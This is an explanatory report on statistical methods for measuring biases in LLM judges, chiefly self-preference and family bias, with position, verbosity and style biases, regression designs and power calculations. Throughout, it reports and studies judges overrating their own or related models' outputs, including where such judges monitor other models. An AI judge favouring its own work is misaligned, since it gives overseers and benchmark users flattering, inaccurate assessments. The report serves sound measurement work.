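# Measuring biases in LLM judges with control groups: from self-preference to position, verbosity and style

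## What LLM judges do and why a raw gap is not yet a bias

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to score or compare the outputs of language models, sometimes including its own. The judge reads a prompt, one or more completions (the text that models produced in response to the prompt) and instructions, then returns a score or a verdict, usually with a few lines of reasoning. Developers use LLM judges because much of what people ask of a chatbot has no answer key. A short program can check the solution to an equation but not whether a travel blog post about Hawaii is engaging, and paying people to read thousands of such posts is slow and expensive.

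The name "LLM-as-a-judge" comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The paper compared GPT-4's verdicts with about 3,000 votes by experts and as many by ordinary users. GPT-4 agreed with the humans more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. This result did a lot to make the practice accepted, but a judge with that rate of agreement could still be quite biased, because the rate is the same whether the disagreements are random or all favour one model.

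### Scoring one completion or choosing between two

In pointwise judging, the judge scores a single completion. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints a typical judge prompt, which tells the judge to give its reasoning and then a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In pairwise judging, the judge picks the better of two completions for the same prompt, or declares a tie if the instructions allow it. In listwise judging, the judge ranks several completions at once, but the research on bias mostly concerns scores and pairs.

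Pairwise comparison takes more judgments than pointwise scoring. With nine models, each prompt gives 36 possible pairs but only nine completions to score, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. But as Zheng and colleagues point out, pointwise scores can miss small differences between two completions, and they are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. The format also determines which biases can arise. A judge that sees one completion at a time can't favor the first or second answer, but judges in either format can favor long answers.

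Some prompts also give the judge a reference answer to compare responses against, which helps on factual questions that the judge may not be able to answer correctly itself. A reference answer is different from a reference score, which is an independent measure of quality, such as a set of human ratings, that researchers use to check the judge and never show to it.

### Where judges work

Benchmarks were the first large use of LLM judges. Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions on subjects from roleplay to mathematics, whose answers an LLM judge can grade. AlpacaEval, which tests how well models follow instructions, also relies on an LLM judge. A biased judge can put models in the wrong order on these benchmarks' public rankings.

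When an LLM judge is used in training, its preferences can end up in the next model. If the judge favours long answers, a model trained on its verdicts may learn to write long answers. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes a rough split between the uses of pairwise verdicts and pointwise scores. Pairwise verdicts supply the preference data from which models learn what people like, while pointwise scores are used where a system needs a number on a fixed scale, as in reward modelling (training a separate model to score behaviour) or grading student work.

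Judges also help to watch over other models. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, name guardrails and monitoring, alongside training, as work that self-preferring judges could contaminate. The volume of material explains why developers automate such work at all. At Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, a monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of them to humans, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

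In a recent case from the same company, the judge and the thing being judged belong to the same model line. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude carries out. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records of July 2026 and grouped them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude investigated how the work on these tasks proceeded and how much of it AI did. A separate Claude evaluator then assigned a level of automation, on a scale from no AI involvement to fully autonomous operation. Mint reports that Claude's share at the second-highest level, where AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt and a human supervises, was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February.

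This is pointwise judging against a rubric, with a Claude model rating Claude's contribution. Neither the design nor the 26% figure shows whether the ratings are inflated, since a judge that is too generous to Claude could produce that figure, and so could an accurate judge at a company that relies heavily on Claude. Telling the two apart would require at least some human ratings of the same tasks and some tasks in which another developer's model did the work.

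### What counts as a bias

In this report, a bias is a systematic departure from a stated reference that depends on a feature that should not count. A judge that gives a completion 4 today and 3 tomorrow is unreliable, but if its errors cancel out over many completions, they are not systematic and so not a bias. A judge that scores every text half a point below the human graders does depart from its reference systematically, but this is not a bias either, because the departure does not depend on any feature of the text. Such strictness is a problem for anyone who needs absolute scores, but it does not change the ranking of the models.

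Researchers have to state which reference they compare the judge against, because there are several candidates and they disagree. Human ratings are the usual choice, but people can be inconsistent too. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested human evaluators with the consistency tests it had devised for LLM judges, and found substantial inconsistency on complex tasks. A judge that differs from the human ratings may therefore be closer to the truth.

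Someone also has to decide what "ought not to count", and that depends on the purpose of the grading. A judge should consider length when grading for conciseness, but a bonus for length is an error when grading for factual accuracy.

With that in hand, the particular biases are quick to define.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own completions over equally good ones by others. Some papers call it self-bias, and Zheng and colleagues call it self-enhancement bias, a term they borrowed from social psychology. Family bias is the same tendency towards completions by other models from the judge's developer or model line, as when one GPT model overrates another.

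A judge has position bias if it favours an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, such as first. It has verbosity bias if it favours a longer answer more than its quality warrants, and style bias if it favours one format over another when the content is the same. The standard example of style bias compares markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) with plain prose.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, puts four of these on one scale. He builds pairs of completions for which the right verdict should be a tie, names one member of each pair the target, and computes

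b = P(judge prefers the target) − P(judge prefers the other).

The target is the answer in the first slot for position bias, the longer answer for verbosity bias, the markdown version for style bias, and the answer from the judge's own model family for self-preference (which, as defined above, includes family bias). If a judge picks the markdown version in 60 pairs out of 100, picks the plain version in 20, and calls the rest ties, then b = 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. A value of zero means no lean toward either answer, and a negative value means a lean away from the target.

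The score is reliable only if the two answers in each pair are equally good. For position bias, this assumption holds by construction because Soumik shows the judge the same text twice. It is much weaker for self-preference, because the answers come from two different models and one may be better. A positive b then measures an unknown mixture of favouritism and good judgment.

### Two simple measures and four averages

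The early work on self-preference has the same difficulty. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) sorts that work into two approaches, each of which amounts to a single subtraction. An invented example shows what goes wrong. Suppose an LLM judge and a group of human raters score the same completions from 1 to 5, and the judge generated some of them.

| Average score | Judge's own completions | Other models' completions | Own minus others |
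|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 4.4 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Humans | 4.3 | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Judge minus humans | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

One approach uses only the judge's row. The judge gives its own completions 4.4 and everyone else's 4.0, so it favours itself by 0.4. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) measured self-preference by a difference of this kind in their study of whether models recognise their own writing. But the humans, who have no reason to favour the judge, also rate its completions higher, by 0.2. So half of the judge's gap is a difference in quality that it correctly detected. Roytburg and colleagues give the extreme case, in which a strong model compares itself with a far weaker one, votes for itself every time, and is correct every time.

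The other approach compares the judge's score with the human score on the judge's own completions only. The judge gives 4.4 and the humans give 4.3, so the measured self-preference is 0.1. This controls for quality, since both scores are for the same texts, but it ignores how the judge scores other models. The judge scores their completions 0.1 lower than the humans do. Relative to the humans, the judge therefore favors its own completions by 0.2, and this approach measures only half of that.

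Each of the simple measures is thus the quantity one wants plus a second quantity that has nothing to do with favouritism:

- the judge's own-minus-others gap = difference in quality + excess favour, or 0.4 = 0.2 + 0.2
- the judge-minus-human gap on its own completions = the judge's general leniency + excess favour, or 0.1 = −0.1 + 0.2

In this example the first measure is too high and the second too low, but that depends on the numbers. If the humans had given the judge's own completions 4.5 and the other scores were unchanged, both the judge and the humans would rate those completions 0.4 above the others, and the excess would be zero. If instead the human scores were unchanged and the judge had given the other models 4.2, it would still be 0.1 above the humans on its own completions, but also on everyone else's, so the excess would again be zero. The first measure can also miss a bias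 entirely. If the judge gives 4.2 to all completions, while the humans give 4.0 to the judge's own and 4.2 to the others, the first measure is zero but the excess is 0.2.

Zheng and colleagues encountered the problem with the second measure in their own data. They compared the share of contests each model won under an LLM judge with its share under human voters. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than the humans did, and Claude-v1, an early Claude model, gave itself one 25% higher. But both judges also raised some other models above their human win rates, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data, and that the differences were too small, to show whether self-preference existed. They were right, because a judge's high score for itself does not show self-preference when the judge also scores other models highly.

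Subtracting both nuisances gives the figure in the bottom right corner of the table, which can be calculated as either 0.4 − 0.2 or 0.1 − (−0.1). The other models' completions are the control group. Because the judge did not write them, they show how its scores differ from the humans' when self-preference is impossible. Spiliopoulou and colleagues make this comparison with a regression, which also allows for a judge whose scores are spread more narrowly or widely than the humans', and for uncertainty that the four averages alone do not show.

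### From one bias to the others

Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest that their approach should work for any bias, not only self-preference. It requires a distinct control group of completions to which the bias does not apply, and a benchmark reference score, such as human annotations, for the judge to match. They leave applying it to other biases to future work.

The method's two conditions seem mild, but they may be harder to meet for biases other than self-preference. Self-preference has a ready control group because most of the completions' authors are not the judge. Every answer in a pairwise prompt has a position and a length, so it is not obvious which completions are unaffected by biases toward either. But an experimenter can swap two answers, pad one, or remove its markdown, and see how the verdict changes. Authorship is harder to manipulate because, as Zheng and colleagues noted,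 one cannot easily rewrite a response in another model's style without changing its quality. Control groups may therefore be easiest to create for biases like position and length, where they are hard to find among existing completions.

The table cannot show whether self-preference is tied to these other biases. The excess of 0.2 measures how much the judge favours its own completions beyond what the humans think they deserve, but it does not identify what the judge is responding to. Suppose the judge prefers long answers, the humans do not care about length, and the judge's own completions happen to be long. The table would look exactly the same, and the whole 0.2 would be due to a preference for length. Spiliopoulou and colleagues list this as a limitation: their estimate assumes that the judge and the humans share any preference for length or style. Where they do not, the difference can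 be mistaken for self-preference, or can cancel it out if the judge's own completions are the shorter ones.

Length would then be a mediator, a feature through which authorship affects the score. Quality in the table is a confounder. It is associated with authorship, and the judge is supposed to reward it, so the measurement has to remove its effect. Whether to remove a mediator's effect as well depends on the purpose of the measurement. For someone reading a leaderboard, the unearned 0.2 distorts the ranking whatever its source. But someone who wants to repair the judge needs to know the source, because hiding which model wrote each answer will not stop the judge from favoring longer answers. Finding out how much of the 0.2 comes from length requires first measuring verbosity bias on its own.

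## The regression that separates self-preference from quality

The figure in the bottom right corner of the table of four averages is a difference of differences, the judge's gap minus the humans' gap:

(4.4 − 4.0) − (4.3 − 4.1) = 0.2.

Economists use the same arithmetic to estimate the effect of a law, by comparing the change in places that passed it with the change in places that did not.

### Why the slope matters

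The subtraction is right only if the judge passes on differences in quality at full size. A judge that avoids the ends of the scale may put two completions 0.8 points apart where the humans put them a full point apart. For such a judge the humans' gap of 0.2 accounts for only 0.16 of the judge's gap, and the estimate becomes

0.4 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.24.

Plain subtraction understated the self-preference here because the judge's own completions were better than the others. If they had been 0.2 worse, it would have overstated the self-preference by the same 0.04. In general, plain subtraction gives the true self-preference plus (slope − 1) × (the humans' gap). When the slope is below 1, strong models therefore look less biased than they are, and weak models look more biased.

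A judge that gives nearly everything the same score has a slope near zero. If its own completions are poor, scoring them the same as everything else looks like self-preference. Something like this may explain a result in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each picked 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, and repeated this 30 times. Each model then scored all 300 selections on a 7-point scale without knowing which model had made them. The regression allowed for each judge's severity and for the quality of each model's selections, as rated by the judges as a group, but it gave every judge the same slope on quality. It estimated self-preference at 0.18 points, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.23.

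Two of the ten judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, placed at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores. Without them, the estimate fell to 0.003, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.06. Chae and colleagues attribute the earlier figure to these two judges' inflated ratings. The formula above suggests how the inflation could arise. If the other judges gave those two models' selections low ratings, a judge whose own scores barely vary would appear to favour itself.

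Estimating the slope requires a judge's score and a human score for each completion, because four averages are not enough. When the judge's scores are plotted against the human scores, other models' completions fall around a line, and the steepness of that line is the slope. The judge's own completions fall around a parallel line, and the vertical distance between the two lines is the self-preference. Spiliopoulou and colleagues illustrate this with simulated scores, using a slope of 0.8 and a self-preference of 0.25. For a completion with a reference score of 0.5, the judge gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 if another model wrote it and 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65 if the judge wrote it.

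### The terms of the equation

The full regression fits such lines for all the judges at once:

judge's score = α + δⱼ + βⱼ × reference score + γⱼ × own + λ_F × relative + η_d + ε

Here j is the judge, F is the judge's model family, and d is the quality dimension being judged, such as helpfulness. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the completion and 0 otherwise, and "relative" is 1 if another model from the judge's family wrote it and 0 otherwise. Ordinary least squares finds the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors.

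- α is a common starting level for all scores.
- δⱼ is the judge's intercept, which absorbs its general leniency or strictness.
- βⱼ is the judge's slope, the number of points by which its score rises when the reference score rises by one.
- γⱼ is the self-preference, in points, after allowing for everything else in the equation.
- λ_F is the family bias, with one value for all the judges in a family.
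- η_d shifts all scores on a dimension up or down, in case LLM judges as a group are stricter than humans about, say, conciseness.
- ε is whatever remains.

The indicator for relatives is 0 for the judge's own completions, so γⱼ is the whole bonus a judge gives its own completions rather than the amount it adds to the family bonus.

Giving relatives their own term also narrows the control group from all completions by other models to those by models from other families. When GPT-4o is the judge, the control group includes the Claude, Llama and Mistral models but not GPT-3.5 Turbo. Without the family term, any favour towards GPT-3.5 Turbo would raise the control group's average and make GPT-4o's self-preference look smaller.

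A family here is a developer's product line, but models can be related in other ways. *Preference Leakage* (2026) reports that judges favour student models trained on data from the judge or one of its relatives. If another developer trains a model on text from GPT-4o, the regression still treats that model as an unrelated control and so underestimates the bias.

The equation also lacks a term for the model that wrote the completion. Suppose all nine judges score GPT-4o's completions 0.02 higher than the humans do. The regression would then give GPT-4o a self-preference of about 0.02, even though it scores its own completions the same as the other eight judges do. Ruling this out requires comparing different judges' scores on the same model's completions.

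Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, make this comparison for family bias. Four model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) judged pairs of completions from the same four families, though no judge saw its own text. Each verdict divides one unit of support between two completions, so no judge can be lenient with everyone. The average support that judge j gives to candidate c is then

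P(j, c) = 0.5 + b_c + g_jc,

where b_c is the general strength of the candidate family and g_jc is what this judge adds for this candidate. The obvious measure of family bias is the judge's support for its own family minus its average support for the other three. This works out at 4/3 × (b + g) for the family in question, so it rises with the family's strength. Across the four families it correlated at 0.95 with a separate estimate of strength.

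Holding the candidate fixed and changing the judge removes b and leaves 4/3 × g. (The factor is 4/3 because the g values for one candidate sum to zero. If its own family's judge adds g, the other three judges average −g/3.) The difference this makes is large:

| Family | Own judge's support | Same judge's support for the other families | Other judges' support for this family | Naive bias | Corrected bias |
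|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

Qwen and Yi are equally biased by the corrected measure, although the naive measure shows a heavy bias for Qwen and none for Yi. The naive measure missed Yi's bias because Yi's completions were weak. All four families had a positive corrected bias, with an average of 0.067.

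This method needs no human scores, but it drops the judge's slope and assumes that all judges respond to quality alike. To combine the two approaches, one could add an effect for each author to the equation from Spiliopoulou and colleagues, since nine judges scored every model in their study. The coefficient γⱼ would then measure how much more a judge favors its own completions than the other judges do.

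### What the study found

Spiliopoulou and colleagues took 596 prompts from public datasets, about two thirds of them open-ended questions and the rest news articles to summarise. They left out harmful requests and those that are mostly a matter of taste, such as requests for a joke. Nine models answered every prompt, which gave 5,364 completions:

- Claude v2, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet
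- GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o
- Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B
- Mistral 7B and Mistral Large

The same nine models then served as judges, scoring each completion pointwise for completeness, conciseness, logical robustness, logical correctness, helpfulness and faithfulness to the source. Three trained human raters scored each completion with the same rubric, and the mean of their ratings is the reference score. The team collected the completions and the judges' scores in November 2024.

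GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own completions. The two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own completions lower than their quality warranted. The Claude and GPT judges also favoured completions from other models in their own family, but the Llama and Mistral judges did not.

These effects are small. Spiliopoulou and colleagues compare the self-preference with a gap of 0.02 between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a scale with a maximum of 1. If ratings from 1 to 5 map evenly onto scores from 0 to 1, each step is worth 0.25, so a bonus of 0.02 amounts to one extra step in every 12 or 13 ratings, too little to notice by reading the verdicts. But most of the average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, so a bonus of 0.02 can decide which model comes first.

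Self-preference varied across the six dimensions. When the team fitted the equation to each dimension separately, the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had their highest self-preference on logical correctness, and Mistral Large had its highest on faithfulness. Llama 3 8B underrated its own outputs most on faithfulness, where the human raters saw hardly any difference between the models. Most judges favoured their own outputs more on open-ended questions than on summaries. The summarisation datasets are older, and the team suggests that developers may have trained the judges on preferences for other authors' summaries, but it could not test this without access to the training data.

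Apart from a check on length, the study tried five changes to see whether the results depended on its choices.

The first two checks change the form of the equation. An ordered logistic regression, which treats ratings as ordered categories rather than evenly spaced numbers, again gave positive self-preference estimates for the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. So did a model that allows a curved relationship between human and judge scores.

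For the third check, the team replaced the human reference with judges from one model family. It removed that family's completions and used the average of the family's scores as the reference for the other judges, so that no reference judge scored its own family's completions. The pattern held, including the family bias of the Claude and GPT judges.

Removing the weakest models, such as Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, lowered all the self-preference estimates slightly, though those for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed significant. Spiliopoulou and colleagues think a narrower range of quality leaves less room for the scores to differ. The judges may also mark weak answers down more than a straight line predicts, which would lower the control group's scores and inflate the self-preference estimates for the other models.

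The last check used an older dataset, HELM-Instruct, which has answers from four models and ratings by crowdworkers. The judges were GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. Both favoured their own answers, GPT-4 slightly more. The control groups are tiny, and GPT-4's has only two models because GPT-3.5 Turbo is excluded as a relative.

These checks make it unlikely that the main pattern comes from the choice of equation or from the human raters alone. However, none of them adds an effect for the model that wrote the answer, so they cannot rule out a preference for GPT-4o's answers that all LLM judges share. Newer models have also replaced all nine in the study, so its estimates should not be used to correct a judge in 2026, though the equation can be refitted to any set of models.

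### How certain the estimates are

Spiliopoulou and colleagues call an estimate significant if its 90% confidence interval excludes zero. A judge with no self-preference would still get a significant estimate one time in ten. With nine independent, unbiased judges, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%. A 95% interval is about a fifth wider and halves the false alarm rate for each judge, and there are standard corrections for testing many judges at once. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for comparing models that offers two such corrections and applies the chosen one across every comparison made, not only those an analyst might prefer to report. False alarms are a poor explanation for the whole pattern, since the positive results cluster in two families and recur in a second dataset, but they could account for a single judge whose interval barely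 excludes zero.

The crowding of scores near the top is harder to fix. A judge cannot give itself a bonus on a completion that already deserves full marks. If 80% of a judge's completions are perfect and it adds 0.10 to each of the remaining 20%, the average bonus is 0.02. That average is correct for those prompts, but it would be larger on harder prompts, where more completions have room for a bonus. Unlike linear regression, ordered logistic regression accounts for the top of the scale, but it cannot recover the bonus a judge would have given with more room.

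The same example shows the problem with using one slope for own and other completions. The equation assumes that the two lines are parallel, so that a judge adds the same amount to its good answers as to its bad ones. But a judge that overlooks its own mistakes adds almost nothing to its good answers and a lot to its bad ones, which makes the line for its own completions flatter. Adding a term for own × reference score would let the slopes differ and show where on the scale the judge favours its own completions. This matters because the favouritism may be greatest where it does the most harm. Roytburg and colleagues define self-preference by the inferior answers alone, as the excess probability that a judge favours its own inferior output over a similarly inferior one from another model, and measure it with matched controls.

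The study uses White standard errors, which remain valid when some ratings are noisier than others but treat every rating as independent. A judge gives up to 54 ratings for one prompt, six for each of nine completions. If it overrates its own answer for helpfulness, it will probably overrate the same answer for completeness, so the six ratings of that answer contain less information than six ratings of unrelated answers.

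Grouping the errors by prompt, which statisticians call clustering, allows for this. The estimates stay the same and only their intervals change. The usual guide to the size of the change is the design effect,

1 + ρ(n − 1),

which *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, applies to repeated ratings. Here n is the number of ratings in a group and ρ the correlation between them. Six ratings with a correlation of 0.3 give 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.5, and the standard error grows by the square root of this, about 1.6. Take an invented self-preference of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.008. Its 90% interval runs from 0.007 to 0.033. Multiply the standard error by 1.6 and the interval runs from just below zero to 0.041, so the effect is no longer significant.

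Corrections of this size occur in practice. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared the two kinds of standard error on real results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered error was 1.34 points and the naive one was 0.44. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), on political framing in language models, repeated its analyses with clustered errors. The large effects survived but several of the small ones did not, which matters here because a self-preference of 0.02 is a small effect.

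Still, clustering would not necessarily widen the intervals for self-preference. The judge's own completion and the control completions answer the same prompt. If the judge misreads the prompt and marks all nine answers down, the mistake cancels in the comparison, and standard errors that ignore the grouping are too large. Errors shared by the six ratings of a single answer have the opposite effect, making those standard errors too small. We can only find out which effect is stronger by running the clustered version, and the study's data are public.

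The 596 prompts are enough for clustering standard errors by prompt. Clustered errors become unreliable with few groups, and *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50. The data can support conclusions about these nine judges, but generalizing to LLM judges as a whole is difficult because each model then counts as only one observation. According to *GYROval*, tests on panels of 11 to 20 models produce false positives 8% to 12% of the time when the nominal rate is 5%.

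When Chae and colleagues kept all ten judges but let self-preference differ from judge to judge, the estimate stayed at 0.18, but the interval widened to between −0.08 and 0.44. The judges differed so much that their average was not very informative.

### How many prompts it takes to detect 0.02

The easiest way to plan a study is to reduce each prompt to one number. For each prompt, the judge's gap is its average rating of its own completion over the six dimensions minus its average rating of the control completions. The human gap is the same difference calculated from the human scores. The excess favour on that prompt is the judge's gap minus the judge's slope times the human gap, and its mean over all prompts estimates the self-preference. Because each prompt contributes only one number, correlations among the ratings within a prompt no longer distort the analysis.

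Miller gives the formula for the number of independent questions needed to detect a difference δ. With s for the standard deviation of the excess from prompt to prompt, it becomes

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × s² / δ².

The value of z₁ depends on the significance level (1.96 for 5%, 1.645 for 10%), and z₂ is 0.84 if the study is to have an 80% chance of finding a real effect. For δ = 0.02:

| Standard deviation s | Prompts needed at the 5% level | Prompts needed at the 10% level |
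|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 200 | about 150 |
| 0.2 | about 790 | about 620 |
| 0.3 | about 1,770 | about 1,390 |

A study with 596 prompts is therefore large enough to detect an effect of 0.02 at the 10% level if s is just under 0.2, but too small if the excess varies more. A pilot with a hundred or so prompts gives a usable estimate of s. Detecting an effect on a single dimension takes more prompts than detecting one on the average over six, because one rating is noisier than the mean of several. Halving the effect to 0.01 quadruples every number in the table.

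Asking the judge to score each completion several times averages out the randomness in its answers but not the real differences between prompts. In an example by Miller that compares two models on 198 questions, using ten answers per question instead of one lowered the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. More answers could never bring it to zero. The standard error must also be computed from the averages of the repeated scores, because counting each score as a new prompt would make the study look larger than it is.

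The formula treats the slope as known and ignores the top of the scale, so a simulation is safer for scores as crowded as these. *evalci* offers a simulated power analysis for comparing two models' accuracy, and the same approach works here. The simulation starts by removing any self-preference from the pilot data. Each run then draws whole prompts at random from that data, adds 0.02 to the judge's scores for its own completions, capping them at the maximum, fits the regression with clustered errors, and records whether it detects the effect. If 800 of 1,000 runs detect it, the sample is large enough for 80% power.

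### Subtracting the bias from new scores

Once they have the estimates, Spiliopoulou and colleagues propose to subtract them from the judge's ratings. The judge's own completions lose γ, those of its relatives lose λ, and all others keep their scores. This can continue after the human raters have gone home, as long as the new completions have "similar characteristics" to the old ones. With an invented γ of 0.02 and λ of 0.01:

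| Author | Judge's average | Correction | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge itself | 0.95 | −0.02 | 0.93 |
| A relative | 0.93 | −0.01 | 0.92 |
| An unrelated model | 0.94 | 0 | 0.94 |

The correction drops the judge from first place to second. Whether that drop is justified depends on the uncertainty of both the scores and the correction. If the gap between the judge and the unrelated model has a standard error of 0.006 and γ has one of 0.008, the corrected gap has a standard error of √(0.006² + 0.008²) = 0.01. The unrelated model leads by 0.01, with a 95% interval from about −0.01 to 0.03, so the two are statistically tied.

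Subtracting the estimated bonus is safest for averages over many completions of the kind used to estimate it, with the same judge version, instructions and rubric. It is unsafe for single completions. If a judge overrates only its own bad answers and its average bonus is 0.02, subtracting 0.02 from every score makes the scores of its good answers too low and leaves most of the bonus on its bad ones. For the same reason, the correction fails if the new prompts are much harder than those used for the estimate.

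Estimates of self-preference also don't transfer well between tasks. Self-preference in the study varied with the dimension and between questions and summaries, so a correction for logical correctness should come from scores for logical correctness. Awuni and colleagues recomputed their family bias in 72 ways, changing the treatment of ties, the source of the prompts and the size of the judges. The bias was always positive but ranged from 0.039 to 0.231, so an estimate from one set-up could be wrong by a factor of almost six in another.

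A fixed correction works particularly badly in training. If a developer trains a model on the judge's corrected scores, the model may learn to produce more of whatever the judge overrates, and its completions soon stop resembling the ones used to estimate the bias. The developer would have to collect new human ratings and re-estimate the bias as training goes on.

When humans have rated some of the new completions, it is better to use those ratings directly. Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend stratified prediction-powered inference, which takes the judge's average over all completions and corrects it by the judge's average error on the few that humans have also rated. The method makes a separate correction for each combination of quality dimension and whether the model that wrote the completion belongs to the judge's family. The corrections thus come from the judge's errors on the new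 completions instead of a coefficient from an earlier study.

*CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark for risks to children, gets adjusted model scores directly from a regression, without a separate subtraction. Its judges (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) decide whether a response is unacceptable, and a logistic regression predicts each verdict from the judge, the responding model and whether the two belong to the same family. The judges were somewhat less likely to reject responses from their own family. The coefficients for the responding models already account for this bias, so they can be used to rank the models, and their standard errors include the uncertainty about the bias. But all three judges share one same-family coefficient. If only one judge favours its family, the regression corrects that family's scores too little and wrongly lowers the scores of the other two families.

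## Choosing the reference that stands in for quality

The regression treats any part of the judge's score gap that the reference score doesn't explain as self-preference. If human raters score two completions equally when one is better, a judge that correctly prefers the better one looks biased. Researchers have used three kinds of reference: human ratings, answers checked by a program or against an answer key, and verdicts from a panel of other models.

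### Human ratings

Human ratings measure what readers think of a completion when they apply a rubric. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng define self-preference as a model rating its own texts above others that human annotators consider equally good.

Human annotations are the most expensive reference. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* that annotating 2,000 completions costs $5,000 to $7,500, with three annotators per completion, two to three minutes per annotation and pay of $25 an hour. At the same rates, annotating the 5,364 completions that Spiliopoulou and colleagues used would cost about $13,000 to $20,000.

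Even trained raters disagree a good deal. Spiliopoulou and colleagues planted completions with an obvious fault, such as reversed word order or an answer to a different prompt, and replaced the work of annotators who repeatedly missed them. They also compared the annotators' ratings of 210 completions with those of a more expert team. The annotators' ratings fell within the range of three expert ratings 91% of the time, but the rank correlation between the two teams' average ratings was only 0.33 across the six dimensions, and 0.12 for conciseness.

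People and LLM judges may also share biases. Spiliopoulou and colleagues cite earlier work that found gender, authority and style biases in both. This is unsurprising, since developers train models on human preferences.

### Answers that a program or key can check

For calculations, multiple-choice questions and code, the reference can be the correct result, an answer key or a set of tests. Such a reference measures only correctness. Once someone has written the key or the tests, checking another answer takes almost no effort. The headings and long words that a judge favors also don't affect whether an answer matches the key, although the key can contain errors.

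*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) uses tasks in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming to separate legitimate self-preference, where the judge's own answer is objectively better, from harmful self-preference, where it is objectively worse. An invented example shows why one overall rate of self-preference is not enough. In it, two judges each compare their own answers with another model's on 400 problems that either the judge or the other model solved, but not both.

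| | Strong judge | Weak judge |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer right | 300 problems, votes for itself on 285 | 100 problems, votes for itself on 80 |
| Own answer wrong | 100 problems, votes for itself on 60 | 300 problems, votes for itself on 120 |
| Votes for itself that were deserved | 285 of 345, or 83% | 80 of 200, or 40% |
| Wrong answers of its own that it preferred | 60% | 40% |

Across seven model families, the study found that stronger judges chose their own answers more often than weaker judges did, and that most of those choices were correct. But when their own answers were wrong, stronger judges were also more likely to choose them. Having the judge write out a long chain of reasoning before its verdict reduced this harmful self-preference.

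Roytburg and colleagues point out that a judge may choose badly on questions it cannot answer, whoever wrote the answers. The 60% is therefore not necessarily favouritism towards the judge's own work, because the answer key shows that the vote was wrong but not that authorship caused it.

An answer key also can't be used to rank two answers that are both right or both wrong. The study extended its findings to tasks without a key, using data from LMArena, a site where people vote between chatbots' answers, but quality there is again a matter of opinion.

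### Panels of other models

A panel of LLM judges measures the shared opinion of its members. It can score any kind of text cheaply. Yang and colleagues paid $77.81 for two models to score 2,000 completions, or about two cents per score.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, use a panel to calculate what they call the DBG score, the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge. They start from a standard model of pairwise choice. Let q be the difference in quality between the judge's own answer and the other one, and let a be the judge's extra favour for its own. The judge picks its own answer with probability σ(q + a), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. An unbiased judge would pick it with probability σ(q). The DBG score is the average difference over all prompts:

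DBG = average of [σ(q + a) − σ(q)].

The score is the win rate the judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the panel gives them. The panel consisted of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The judges were Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models of various sizes. Chen and colleagues drew 500 examples from each of three datasets (AlpacaEval, a German-to-English translation set and TruthfulQA), showed each pair of answers in both orders and limited answer length.

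Comparing judges with a panel can change which one appears biased. In comparisons between Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Qwen gave itself 52.3% of the wins, Llama gave each model 50.0%, and the panel gave Qwen 54.5%. Relative to the panel, Qwen underrated itself by 2.2 percentage points and Llama overrated itself by 4.5. Without the panel, Qwen would have appeared to be the biased judge.

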